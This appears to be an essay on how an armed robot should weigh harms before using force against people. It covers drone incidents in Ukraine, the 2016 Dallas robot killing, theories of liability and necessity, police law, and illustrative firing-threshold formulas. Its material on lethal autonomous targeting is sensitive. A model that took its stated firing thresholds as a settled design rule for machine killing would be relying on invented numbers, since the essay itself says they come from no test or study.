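# How a robot should weigh harms before using force against people

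## The machines and the decision they would make

Armies, and occasionally police forces, use robots to apply force against people. These ground vehicles and drones carry guns, explosives or less-lethal weapons such as pepper gel and electric shock devices. Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop people without killing them, but they sometimes kill. In most cases a human still decides whether to make each attack. Once software takes over that decision, someone has to specify in advance how sure the machine must be that a person is dangerous, and how much risk to other people is acceptable in stopping that person. Soldiers and police officers have so far judged both on the spot. Law and ethics provide principles for such a rule, but hardly any numbers.

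### Remote control, human approval and autonomy

A human operator chooses every use of force by a remote-controlled robot, such as the bomb-disposal robots that many police forces own. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, compared them to military drones because a person controls every significant movement.

A human-approved system takes over more of the work. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against the Shahed, an attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, explained the procedure in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. The operator watches the targets move in real time, selects one and gives the command to strike. The system then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it and locks on. Fedorov said 95 per cent of the process was automated. Despite the word "autonomously" in the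 headline, a person picks the target, which is an uncrewed drone, and orders the attack.

Both armies in Ukraine use a similar division of labour against ground targets. The operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests in September 2026 in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

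An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One long-established example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles closing on a ship. A crew may supervise it, but according to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, no human can monitor and react at anything like the gun's speed. The mechanism can be simple. Sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a stored target profile, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, notes that the person who switches the weapon on therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

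Military writers usually speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but these labels are loose. *Warfare* applies "on the loop" both to a machine that a supervisor can only interrupt and to a self-aiming rifle that will not fire until a person has selected the target. It classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a zone as "out of the loop", even though its commander can always switch it off, because the gun both selects and engages targets while it is on. That is the sensible place to draw the line, since an off switch helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

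However, nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone needs a designated target or finds its own, because both kinds may share the same airframe, camera and computer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it.

### Status in war, threat in policing

The machine's software would have to establish different facts in war than in policing. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy combatant because of that status alone, even if the combatant is asleep or repairing a truck, unless he has surrendered or wounds have put him out of action. Lawyers call this status-based targeting. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker therefore has to tell the two groups apart and, according to Anews, must also avoid disproportionate harm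 to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Police work under a threat-based rule. Scherer gives the gist of most American departments' policies: officers may use lethal force only when they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent death or serious injury to themselves or a member of the public. Under such a rule there is no class of people whom the police may shoot on sight. A man who has just robbed a bank and thrown his gun away is a criminal, and an officer who shoots him as he stands there with empty hands has no defence in the robbery. (The precise legal tests, which differ between countries, come up in the next section.)

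A machine has to compute status and threat differently. Determining status is essentially classification, which means deciding whether an object belongs to a category on the list. Present software can attempt that. Developers train it on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. To assess threat, the machine must predict what one individual is about to do, and the evidence for that is in his conduct and surroundings more than in his appearance.

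The status rule makes the programmer's task much easier for vehicles but only somewhat easier for people. "Military truck" comes close to being a lawful category of target, but "person" does not, because it includes medics, prisoners and children as well as riflemen. A weapon that attacks people in war would also have to judge conduct to recognise raised hands or a fighter in civilian clothes.

### Dallas, July 2016

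On the night of 7 July 2016 Micah Xavier Johnson, an army veteran, shot twelve police officers in Dallas, Texas, and killed five of them. He then barricaded himself and told negotiators that he would kill more. The police attached an explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, sent it to where he was and detonated the charge, killing him. David Brown, the police chief, said the next morning that his officers "saw no other option but to use our bomb robot", because anything else would have exposed them to grave danger.

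Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, describe the Dallas force as the first to kill a suspect with a robot. The police improvised with a machine that was not designed to kill, as Roberts (2016) pointed out in *Why It’s Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot*, written two days after the shooting, when many details were still unconfirmed. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robotics, told Roberts that the case raised no new legal issue. Calo thought that people accept that police may kill when justified but expect them to use firearms, so a bomb on a robot arm unsettles them. Scherer also saw no new legal issue. He thought that entering the command to set off the bomb was legally no different from a sniper pulling a trigger, and that the operator was as answerable as if he had placed the bomb himself.

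The Dallas case showed that a police force will use a robot to kill when the situation seems desperate enough, and that commentators could treat the killing as covered by the ordinary rule on deadly force. It showed nothing about autonomy, because the robot only carried the bomb. People chose the target, weighed the alternatives and decided when to detonate it. The case would also not have been much of a test for a machine that had to make the decision. There was little doubt that Johnson was a threat, since he had shot a dozen people and said he meant to continue, and the police had already had time to talk to him.

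In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislature, approved a policy letting police use robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at risk. Days later, at a second vote that is normally a formality, a majority voted to forbid this and sent the original policy back for revision, as Tweakers' *Politie San Francisco mag toch geen robots inzetten die mensen kunnen doden* reports. Those robots would also have been remote-controlled.

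### What is in use in late 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting a radio signal. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies them as Molniyas, a type of light fixed-wing aircraft. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front without designating a target there. On arrival, one drone's software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Three civilians died, the youngest a 19-year-old student.

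This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. These sources belong to or work with one side in the war, but the physical evidence is good. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells from $249. According to Ukrainian officials, the module had no encryption, so specialists could read which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. A better-protected computer would have left investigators with far less evidence. Hindustan Times concludes that proof that a weapon chose its own target may exist only in the wreckage, after the strike.

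The software at Zaporizhzhia was searching for a category of object, and the people it killed were bystanders to a failed attack on fuel tanks. Fedorov has described Ukrainian trials that also targeted objects. According to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian news report, he told The Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilian had died.

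Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him from an interview with New Scientist: "Everything it sees will be killed." If he is right, these weapons did select human beings. But the drones sent back no video, so the reported toll, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", is based on what human-piloted drones found when they inspected the area afterwards. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no system that can select and engage targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in drones. His claim is plausible given what the Molniya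 can do, but it is unproven.

Other public statements leave the human role vague. In April 2026 Fedorov spoke of gun turrets that hold positions and identify targets themselves, but Channel 24's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте* does not specify who gives the order to fire. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the Pentagon as saying that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". It also describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved without publicity in April 2026, according to which future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

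When the United Nations and the ICRC jointly appealed for limits in August 2026, a UN spokeswoman described the world as dangerously close to autonomous attacks by machines on people, implying that she thought none had happened yet. An ICRC official said on the same occasion that autonomous weapons already exist, as Voice of America's *ООН та МК Червоного Хреста закликали країни обмежити використання роботів-вбивць* reports. Both statements fit the public evidence. In one well-documented case, an autonomous weapon attacked an object and killed people, but no government has confirmed using one that selects people as targets. The extent of use is also uncertain. In October, a Ukrainian interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) thought Russia's use could hardly be called mass use yet, though he admitted that he lacked the full picture. He expected Russia to scale up fast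 once its systems became stable. States have given their experts until 2028 to work on possible rules.

No police force appears to have announced a machine that selects people by itself. The American debate is still about whether police should arm drones at all. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that the answer depends more on manufacturers' scruples than on law. He cited Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, whose chief executive had just called it misguided for a company to forbid customers to arm its products. The executive had been answering a question about the military, but Guariglia worried that the attitude would carry over to police. By the end of November, he had written *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026),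 which sets out what a prohibition should contain.

### A figure in a school corridor

Suppose a school has a law-enforcement robot that can fire without an operator's approval. No police force is known to have one. The robot's camera shows a man in a corridor holding a long object, with two people in front of him and others further down the corridor behind him. He wears no uniform, though in a school a uniform would not settle whether to fire. The robot's program must choose between firing, doing something milder and doing nothing, and it needs answers to four questions.

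The robot must judge whether a person who seems to be holding a rifle is a threat. The object may be a tripod, a crutch or a prop from the school play, and a real rifle may belong to a plain-clothes officer who arrived first. Treating a harmless person as a threat is a false positive, and treating a real attacker as harmless is a false negative. With the same camera and software, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A robot that fires on weaker evidence will miss fewer attackers but shoot more harmless people.

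The robot has to judge whether force would stop an armed attacker. A shot can miss, or wound him and leave him able to pull a trigger. An electric shock can fail to get through a thick coat. Force that fails can injure people without saving anyone, and it may start the shooting it was meant to prevent.

A bullet that misses the figure or passes through him could hit the people behind him, and either of the two in front may step sideways into the line of fire. At Zaporizhzhia, none of the people who died were at the presumed target.

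If the robot waits another second, the figure may turn and give the camera a clear view of a tripod, or he may raise a rifle. A police officer who hesitates in that corridor also risks his own life, which is one reason officers sometimes fire too early. The robot has no life to lose, so it could wait longer than an officer would, but if the object is a rifle, the two people in front of the figure bear the risk of the delay.

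## When a person may be killed to save others

Even if the robot in the school corridor could see perfectly and knew that the long object was a loaded rifle, it would still need a rule for when to fire. Philosophers have worked on that rule for decades, mostly by inventing examples of violence and asking what each person in them may do. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions on which they generally agree. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the attacker's, and the force must be both proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. Police law usually adds that the threat must be imminent, meaning that the harm is about to happen.

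### Liability

The usual reason for preferring the victim is that the attacker is liable to harm, meaning he has lost, through his own conduct, the right that would normally protect him from defensive force. According to McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), killing a liable person neither wrongs him nor violates his rights, even though he has not consented. A liable person also has no claim to compensation afterwards and is not permitted to fight back (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Defense*, 2021).

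Liability differs from desert. There is a reason to harm someone who deserves it even when no one needs to be harmed, but the reason to harm someone who is merely liable lasts only as long as the danger. Quong, another philosopher of self-defence, gives desert no role in defensive harm. A robot that follows this distinction should not punish anyone, so it should leave a bank robber who has thrown away his gun to the courts.

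Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to be killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a person is liable if he will violate the victim's right not to be killed unless he is killed, even if he cannot help it. Defenders of the culpability account say he must be to blame. McMahan takes a position between these, holding that the person must be morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that is in fact unjustified.

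McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. If one of the two must die, McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver should. But he thinks a man whose mobile phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, even though he is about to kill somebody by pressing a button, because he had no reason to suspect it. Critics reply that the two men differ only in how foreseeable a very unlikely disaster was, which seems a weak basis for deciding who may be killed. McMahan concedes that the moral difference between driver and pedestrian is slight, and thinks it decisive only because the two cannot share the harm.

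Thomson's account would be the easiest to program, since it needs only a forecast of what the person will do unless someone stops him. The other accounts also require facts about his mind. Designers will be tempted to choose Thomson's account because it is easier to compute, but that is no reason to think it correct.

### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Lazar shows that the simple view of necessity, on which force is necessary when no less harmful means would avert the threat, fails when the options have different chances of success. Under the simple view, a defender may not kill an attacker if breaking his leg would save the victim. But in Lazar's example, shooting the attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender, while disarming him, which would result in a broken rib, has a 0.5 chance. A rule that always demanded the least harmful option with some chance of success would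 require disarming him even if the chance were 0.1, while a rule that always allowed the most effective proportionate option would permit killing him to raise the chance from 0.85 to 0.9.

Lazar therefore judges whether an option is necessary by comparing it with the alternatives. He scores each option by the risk of harm it inflicts and the risk of harm it averts. An option is unnecessary if a less harmful alternative exists and the extra harm the option averts does not justify the extra harm it inflicts. For example, he compares an option scored [10, 10] with one scored [15, 14]. The second inflicts five more units of harm but averts only four more, so the defender must reject it.

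Harm is measured in "morally weighted" units, in which a liable person's injuries count for less than a bystander's. McMahan independently reached a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. He describes a victim who can stop a murderer either by breaking the murderer's arm or in a way that breaks an innocent bystander's finger. She should break the arm, even though a broken finger is the smaller injury.

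The comparison also depends on what the defender could know. Lazar imagines a man who shoots an attacker dead without realising that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but Lazar counts it as necessary because a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would have judged it so. If necessity depended on all the facts, hardly any killing in self-defence would count as necessary, since a shot placed elsewhere would nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing him.

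Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive compared with the good achieved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman can prevent a slap only by killing her assailant with a flamethrower, so she must accept the slap. A defender tests proportionality by comparing an option with doing no harm, and necessity by comparing it with every available alternative. Lazar points out that if the defender has at least one proportionate option, which can be doing nothing, any option that passes the necessity test is also proportionate. A robot can nearly always hold its fire. If its program includes "do nothing" among the options and compares every pair, which takes six comparisons for four options, it will also have checked proportionality.

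The role of imminence is less clear. It may matter only because it is good evidence that force is necessary, since there is usually time to call for help, lock a door or talk while the harm is still far off. McMahan asks whether a person who now intends to kill someone later could already be liable, and whether it matters that he has begun to prepare, but he does not settle either question. Requiring imminence is more important for a machine than for a human because a machine acts on forecasts, and a forecast of what a man will do in three seconds is far more reliable than one of what he will do next week.

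### Bystanders and the lesser evil

A bystander has done nothing to lose any rights, so killing one needs a different justification. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an engineer diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many think she may divert it. Under this "lesser evil" justification, the workman keeps his right to life, but the good of saving five outweighs it. Because he keeps that right, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm caused, and many people think that someone owes compensation to the victim or his family. Some philosophers also think the workman may defend himself, even by killing the engineer.

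McMahan thinks a person defending herself must sometimes choose the option that kills more people. In one of his examples, two murderers threaten an innocent woman. She can kill both of them, with a 99 per cent chance of saving herself, or incapacitate them harmlessly by a method that is certain to work but will kill a bystander. In his view, she must kill the murderers, even though two people die instead of one and her own chance of survival is slightly lower.

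"Narrow" proportionality limits harm to people who are liable to some harm, and "wide" proportionality limits harm to everyone else. Narrow proportionality can permit many deaths. If ten men are all trying to murder the same person, it seems proportionate to kill all ten, and philosophers have struggled to explain why there should be any upper limit. Wide proportionality is strict, but nobody has established how strict. When philosophers write that a defender may kill one bystander to save five people but not four, they are assuming a figure for the sake of an example.

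The protection of bystanders is not absolute either. McMahan also imagines a woman who can either kill a murderous attacker or stop him without harming him, but in a way that painfully bruises a bystander. She should bruise the bystander. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, treats liability and lesser evil as two kinds of proportionality that depend on the same variables. A programmer could therefore use one set of estimates for both attackers and bystanders, but give harms to each very different weights. The next section discusses what those weights might be.

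### Four figures in the corridor

Suppose first that the man with the rifle has come to murder pupils and knows what he is doing. He is liable on every account, but that alone does not permit the robot to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts killing an attacker as necessary if it has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 0.1 chance. If breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance, killing him would perhaps not be necessary. So even the easiest of the four cases depends on how well an electric shock works through a winter coat. McMahan holds that a person cannot normally be liable to unnecessary harm, so a needless shot would wrong even this gunman. Helen Frowe thinks he may remain liable to it, although shooting him would still be wrong. On either view, the robot should use the shock if it is nearly as likely to work as shooting him.

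Suppose instead that the man is psychotic and believes that the pupils are about to kill him. He is just as dangerous, but he is not responsible for the danger. On McMahan's account he keeps his rights and has the same moral status as a bystander, so the robot could not shoot him to save one pupil but could shoot him to save twenty, as the lesser evil. Thomson would let the robot shoot in either case. Bazargan (2016) takes a position between them in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*. He counts some people with cognitive impairments as minimally responsible, so a man who partly understands what he is doing might be liable to some degree. McMahan acknowledges that most people think it can be permissible to kill someone who is not responsible for the threat he poses. His account does explain why many people are uneasy about such killings, but a robot that followed it would let a single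 pupil die because the attacker was psychotic.

In the third case, the figure is a twelve-year-old with a realistic toy rifle who poses no threat. Some philosophers think that a prankster who points a convincing fake gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die makes herself liable, because she has culpably provoked a defence. A child at play has not done this, so if the robot fires, it kills someone who has lost no rights, however convincing the toy. The dispute is about how to describe the shooter. McMahan leans towards calling a reasonable but mistaken killing unjustified but excused. Lazar's emphasis on evidence could make the same shot permissible at the time it was fired. The difference may matter little for a human defendant, since both descriptions spare him blame. It matters a good deal for a machine, because excuses apply only after the act, and nobody should program a robot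 to kill on the expectation that the killing will be excused.

In the last case the gunman holds a pupil in front of him. He is liable and she is not, so the robot must apply the narrow test to him and the wide test to her. Unlike a bystander, though, she may benefit from the shot. If he is about to kill her, a shot that might hit her may still be her best chance, and the robot can justify the risk by her own interest. If he means to let her go and shoot the others, the shot only adds to her danger, and the robot needs the lesser-evil justification. Lazar considers a similar choice, in which shooting an attacker will lead him to use someone as a shield but disarming him will not. He suggests that the defender should accept some extra risk to himself to spare the shield. With a robot, that extra risk would fall on the other pupils.

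### The legal tests for police

Blame matters much less in police law. The main international standard is Principle 9 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which lets police use firearms against people only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may do so to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or prevent his escape. The test for shooting to kill is stricter, and police may do it only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of the key norms in them and in an earlier UN code are widely regarded as binding law.

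In the United States, the constitutional test comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to escape. The officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court ruled that police may not use deadly force merely to stop a suspect from escaping. The force must be necessary to prevent the escape, and the officer must have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others.

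*Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned a diabetic man who hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. Police thought this was suspicious, handcuffed him and injured him. The Court set the general standard that force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Judges must allow for the split-second decisions that officers often make in tense, fast-changing circumstances.

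In the latest major ruling, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that judges deciding whether a police shooting was lawful must consider everything relevant that led up to it, because earlier events may make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, with his head above the roof and no view into the car, fired twice and killed him. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

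The European Court of Human Rights had gone further on that point in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, having been told that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car they had parked contained no bomb. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to take life only when the force is absolutely necessary. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to shoot, but it found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life in how it controlled and organised the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had prepared the soldiers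 in a way that made shooting to kill almost automatic.

### Proportionality in war and the hijacked airliner

Proportionality has a different meaning in the law of war. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This calculation leaves out harm to enemy soldiers, and Lazar describes the result as a system of moral weights in which only civilian victims count. The protocol also includes something like a necessity test. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

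A commander may therefore lawfully order an attack that he or she expects to kill civilians. The protocol gives no figure for what is excessive, and civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage might be a bridge, a radar station or a day's delay to an enemy column.

Germany's Constitutional Court refused to let the state make such a trade in peacetime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it as a weapon against people's lives and there was no other way to stop it. In February 2006 the court declared the provision void. It found that the constitution did not allow parliament to authorise a military operation of this kind. It also found that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people aboard would violate their right to life together with their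 dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in a rescue operation for others. (Dignity returns in the section on whether a machine should decide at all.)

The judges rejected several arguments for allowing the plane to be shot down. The constitution protects a life regardless of how long it is likely to last, so it protects passengers who may be about to die anyway. Nobody can assume that people who board an airliner consent to being shot down in it. Regarding the passengers as part of the weapon would deny that they are persons. The judges also doubted that officials on the ground, with minutes to act and incomplete information, could know enough about what was happening on board. They saw no comparable violation if only the attackers were on the aircraft. Their reasoning, which is very close to the philosophers' idea of liability, was that the attackers had brought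 the danger on themselves and could end it by giving up.

The court ruled only on a statute that authorised such killings in advance. It expressly did not decide how criminal law should treat an individual who shot down an airliner anyway, so the ruling is not a flat rejection of the engineer who diverts the trolley. A robot's program is much more like the statute than the individual, because it is a general authorisation, written in calm conditions by people who will not be present, and it will apply to strangers whom nobody has yet identified. A designer who programs a robot to kill one innocent person to save five therefore cannot rely on the sympathy that many people have for the engineer.

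### A shooter with no life to lose

A robot can defend other people, but it cannot act in self-defence. This matters little when the attacker is a culpable gunman, because anyone may act on his liability. It matters more when the attacker is not responsible. Quong and some others hold that a person may give her own life extra weight, and so may kill even an innocent person who threatens it. On this view, a pupil could shoot the psychotic man to save herself, but a passing stranger could not shoot him to save her. The robot is in the stranger's position, since it has no life to favour and no child of its own in the corridor. Philosophers disagree about whether a victim can pass her special permission to someone else.

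Because a robot cannot claim self-defence, many of the lawful grounds for police shootings do not apply to it. If a robot had been clinging to Barnes's car, the danger that persuaded the lower courts would not have existed, and only a threat to other people on the road could have justified the shots. A man who attacks a robot with a crowbar is damaging property, and killing him would be disproportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a complicating case in which an assailant is about to break a woman's finger and thereby stop her from saving someone's life. She may plausibly use more force than the finger alone would warrant. A man who disables a robot as it is about to stop a massacre may likewise be liable to more force than a property offender would be, though how much more is unclear.

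The necessity requirement is also stricter for a robot. Philosophers count injuries to the defender when they compare his options, so he may inflict considerable harm on an attacker to avoid breaking his own arm. Damage to a robot matters only as a repair expense, so the robot can wait for a clearer view, drive between the gunman and the pupils, or grapple with him and take the bullets. It must try any of these that would protect people nearly as well as shooting him would. The Basic Principles recommend shields and bullet-proof vests because better-protected officers have less need of weapons. They also require police to give a clear warning before using firearms, with time to heed it, unless that would endanger the officers or other people or would be pointless. A robot could skip the warning if giving it would endanger people or be pointless, but not to protect itself.

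People sometimes forgive an officer who shoots a child holding a toy gun, partly because he was frightened and had only a second to decide. The allowance in *Graham* for split-second judgements rests on such pressures. A robot is never frightened, and its designers had months to choose the rule. Its mistake may still be excused as unavoidable ignorance, since the toy might have deceived any observer with the same camera. But the designers and the police chief who deploys the robot know beforehand that it will sometimes make this mistake. They are in the position of McMahan's driver, who knowingly takes a small risk with other people's lives, so they cannot claim the innocence of his man with the rigged telephone.

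Replacing a person with a machine changes less in war. A soldier's legal permission to kill enemy combatants never depended on danger to himself, so using a machine does not remove it. Philosophers who think that killing in war is justified only as self-defence or the defence of others would also ask whom the machine was protecting if it attacked, for example, a sleeping soldier.

### Where the tests conflict

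A designer cannot satisfy all of these tests at once, and they conflict most plainly over blame. McMahan would have the robot treat a psychotic gunman much like a bystander, while Principle 9 and *Garner* base the decision on the danger he poses. The legal rule is the better choice for a police robot because it can rarely judge responsibility in the seconds available, and McMahan himself remarks that defenders usually have little reliable information about a threatener's reasons. His view should still influence what the robot tries first. If a man shows signs of being confused or ill, the robot has reason to choose a method he will survive, even if it is somewhat less likely to succeed.

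*Garner* and Principle 9 differ on when police may kill a gunman who has killed two pupils and is running away with his rifle. Under *Garner*, police may shoot him to prevent his escape if they have probable cause to think he remains a serious threat, even if he is not about to shoot anyone. Principle 9 also permits firearms in that situation, but it permits deliberate killing only if it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer on foot may have to choose between shooting and losing sight of him, but a drone can follow him for miles without the pursuit risking anyone's life, and can report his location to officers. A robot should therefore wait for an imminent threat in almost every such case, even where the law would let a human officer fire earlier.

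Another disagreement is over whether the earlier choice of equipment should count in judging necessity. If a robot carries only a rifle, shooting may really be the least harmful effective means it has in the corridor. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man who expects an attack, deliberately leaves his Taser at home and then has to kill his attacker. He plausibly fails the necessity test because he left the Taser behind. Jonas Haeg would count such earlier choices only when the attacker is not culpable. American law has not settled the question, since the Supreme Court declined to address it in *Barnes*, but the European judges in *McCann* found a violation in the planning alone. The European approach suits robots better. Nearly everything that determines whether a robot kills happens before it enters the building, so a court that considered only the final moments would have very little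 human conduct to judge.

The rules conflict most sharply over bystanders. Additional Protocol I allows an army to accept civilian deaths that are not excessive, while the German ruling bars parliament from authorising the killing of innocent passengers, however many people on the ground it would save. If the same armed drone were sold to an army and a police force, its software would need a different rule for each. But a police robot cannot treat every risk to a bystander as forbidden, or a gunman could stop it from shooting by standing in a crowd. The German ruling concerned passengers who were practically certain to die if the missile hit. A shot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a hostage differs from one that is certain to hit her. At some probability between the two, the robot would be sacrificing her to save others, but neither the treaty nor the ruling specifies that probability.

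## Turning the permission into a risk calculation

A programmer who has to choose that probability can start from expected harm. The method is to multiply the harm in each possible outcome of an option by that outcome's probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the lowest total. This is a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar describes an option's expected utility as a probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes.

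All the corridor numbers in this section are illustrative and don't come from any test or study. Their only purpose is to show how the robot's decision depends on the programmer's inputs.

### Counting deaths

The calculation needs five quantities. The threat probability, p, is the robot's estimate of how likely the man with the long object is to seriously harm others unless someone stops him. The number of deaths to expect if he is an attacker and nobody stops him is n, here 2. Firing would prevent a share e of those deaths, here 0.7, since a shot can miss or come too late. The chance that firing kills the man is k, here 0.8. The number of bystander deaths to expect from firing is b, here 0.05, or one death in every twenty shots.

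If the robot holds its fire, people die only if the man is an attacker, so the expected number of deaths is p × n. If it fires, a real attacker still causes the deaths that the shot fails to prevent, which adds p × n × (1 − e) expected deaths. The man dies with probability k whether or not he was dangerous, and the shot kills an expected b bystanders. At p = 0.5, holding fire results in 1.0 expected deaths and firing results in 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.05, or 1.15, so the robot should hold its fire.

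Firing becomes the better option when the deaths it prevents outnumber the deaths it causes:

p × n × e > k + b

Dividing both sides by n × e gives the firing threshold, 0.85 / 1.4, or about 0.61. The formula is crude because it leaves out injuries and the chance that shooting at a harmless man starts a panic or draws fire from a police officer down the corridor.

### Three thresholds from one camera

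This first rule counts the man's death as heavily as a pupil's, even if he came to murder the pupils. Most philosophers would object that such a man is liable to be killed. A second rule therefore gives a real attacker's death no weight at all. The man's death then counts only if he is harmless, which has probability 1 − p:

p × n × e > (1 − p) × k + b

Collecting the terms in p gives a threshold of (k + b) / (n × e + k), which is 0.85 / 2.2, or about 0.39. Not counting attackers' deaths as a harm makes the robot much more likely to shoot, and some of the people it shoots will be harmless.

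The second rule still treats killing an innocent person as no worse than failing to save one. Deontologists, who hold that an act can be wrong even when it has the best outcome, reject that. Lazar, who is one, includes in his list of their commitments that duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to aid. A third rule reflects this by multiplying every innocent death that the robot causes by a weight w:

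p × n × e > w × [(1 − p) × k + b]

The threshold is now w × (k + b) / (n × e + w × k). With w = 10, it is 8.5 / 9.4, or about 0.90.

| Rule | Cost of firing | Firing threshold | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts equally | k + b | 0.61 | Hold | Fire |
| A real attacker's death counts for nothing | (1 − p) × k + b | 0.39 | Fire | Fire |
| In addition, innocent deaths caused by the robot count ten times | 10 × [(1 − p) × k + b] | 0.90 | Hold | Hold |

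The camera, the software and the picture of the man are the same in every row, and only the moral weights differ. A better camera would make p more accurate, but it would not determine whether the threshold should be 0.39 or 0.90. To predict when a robot will shoot, a police chief needs to know its threshold as well as its accuracy.

The weight of ten doesn't come from law or experiment, but the runaway trolley case offers a rough check on it. Anyone who thinks the engineer may kill one workman to save five people must weigh a death she causes at less than five times a death she fails to prevent. Ten is therefore stricter than the common view of the trolley case. A weight of five would put the robot's threshold at 0.79.

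The weight also gives the missing figure for hostages. Even if the robot is certain that the man is an attacker, the third rule lets it fire only while 10 × b is less than the 1.4 lives that firing would save, so the chance of killing a hostage must be below 0.14, or about one in seven. With b at 0.05, a weight above 28 would stop the robot from firing at anyone, because the weighted risk to bystanders would exceed the 1.4 lives that firing could save at most. An absolute ban on killing bystanders is equivalent to an infinite weight, so any chance of killing one would forbid the shot.

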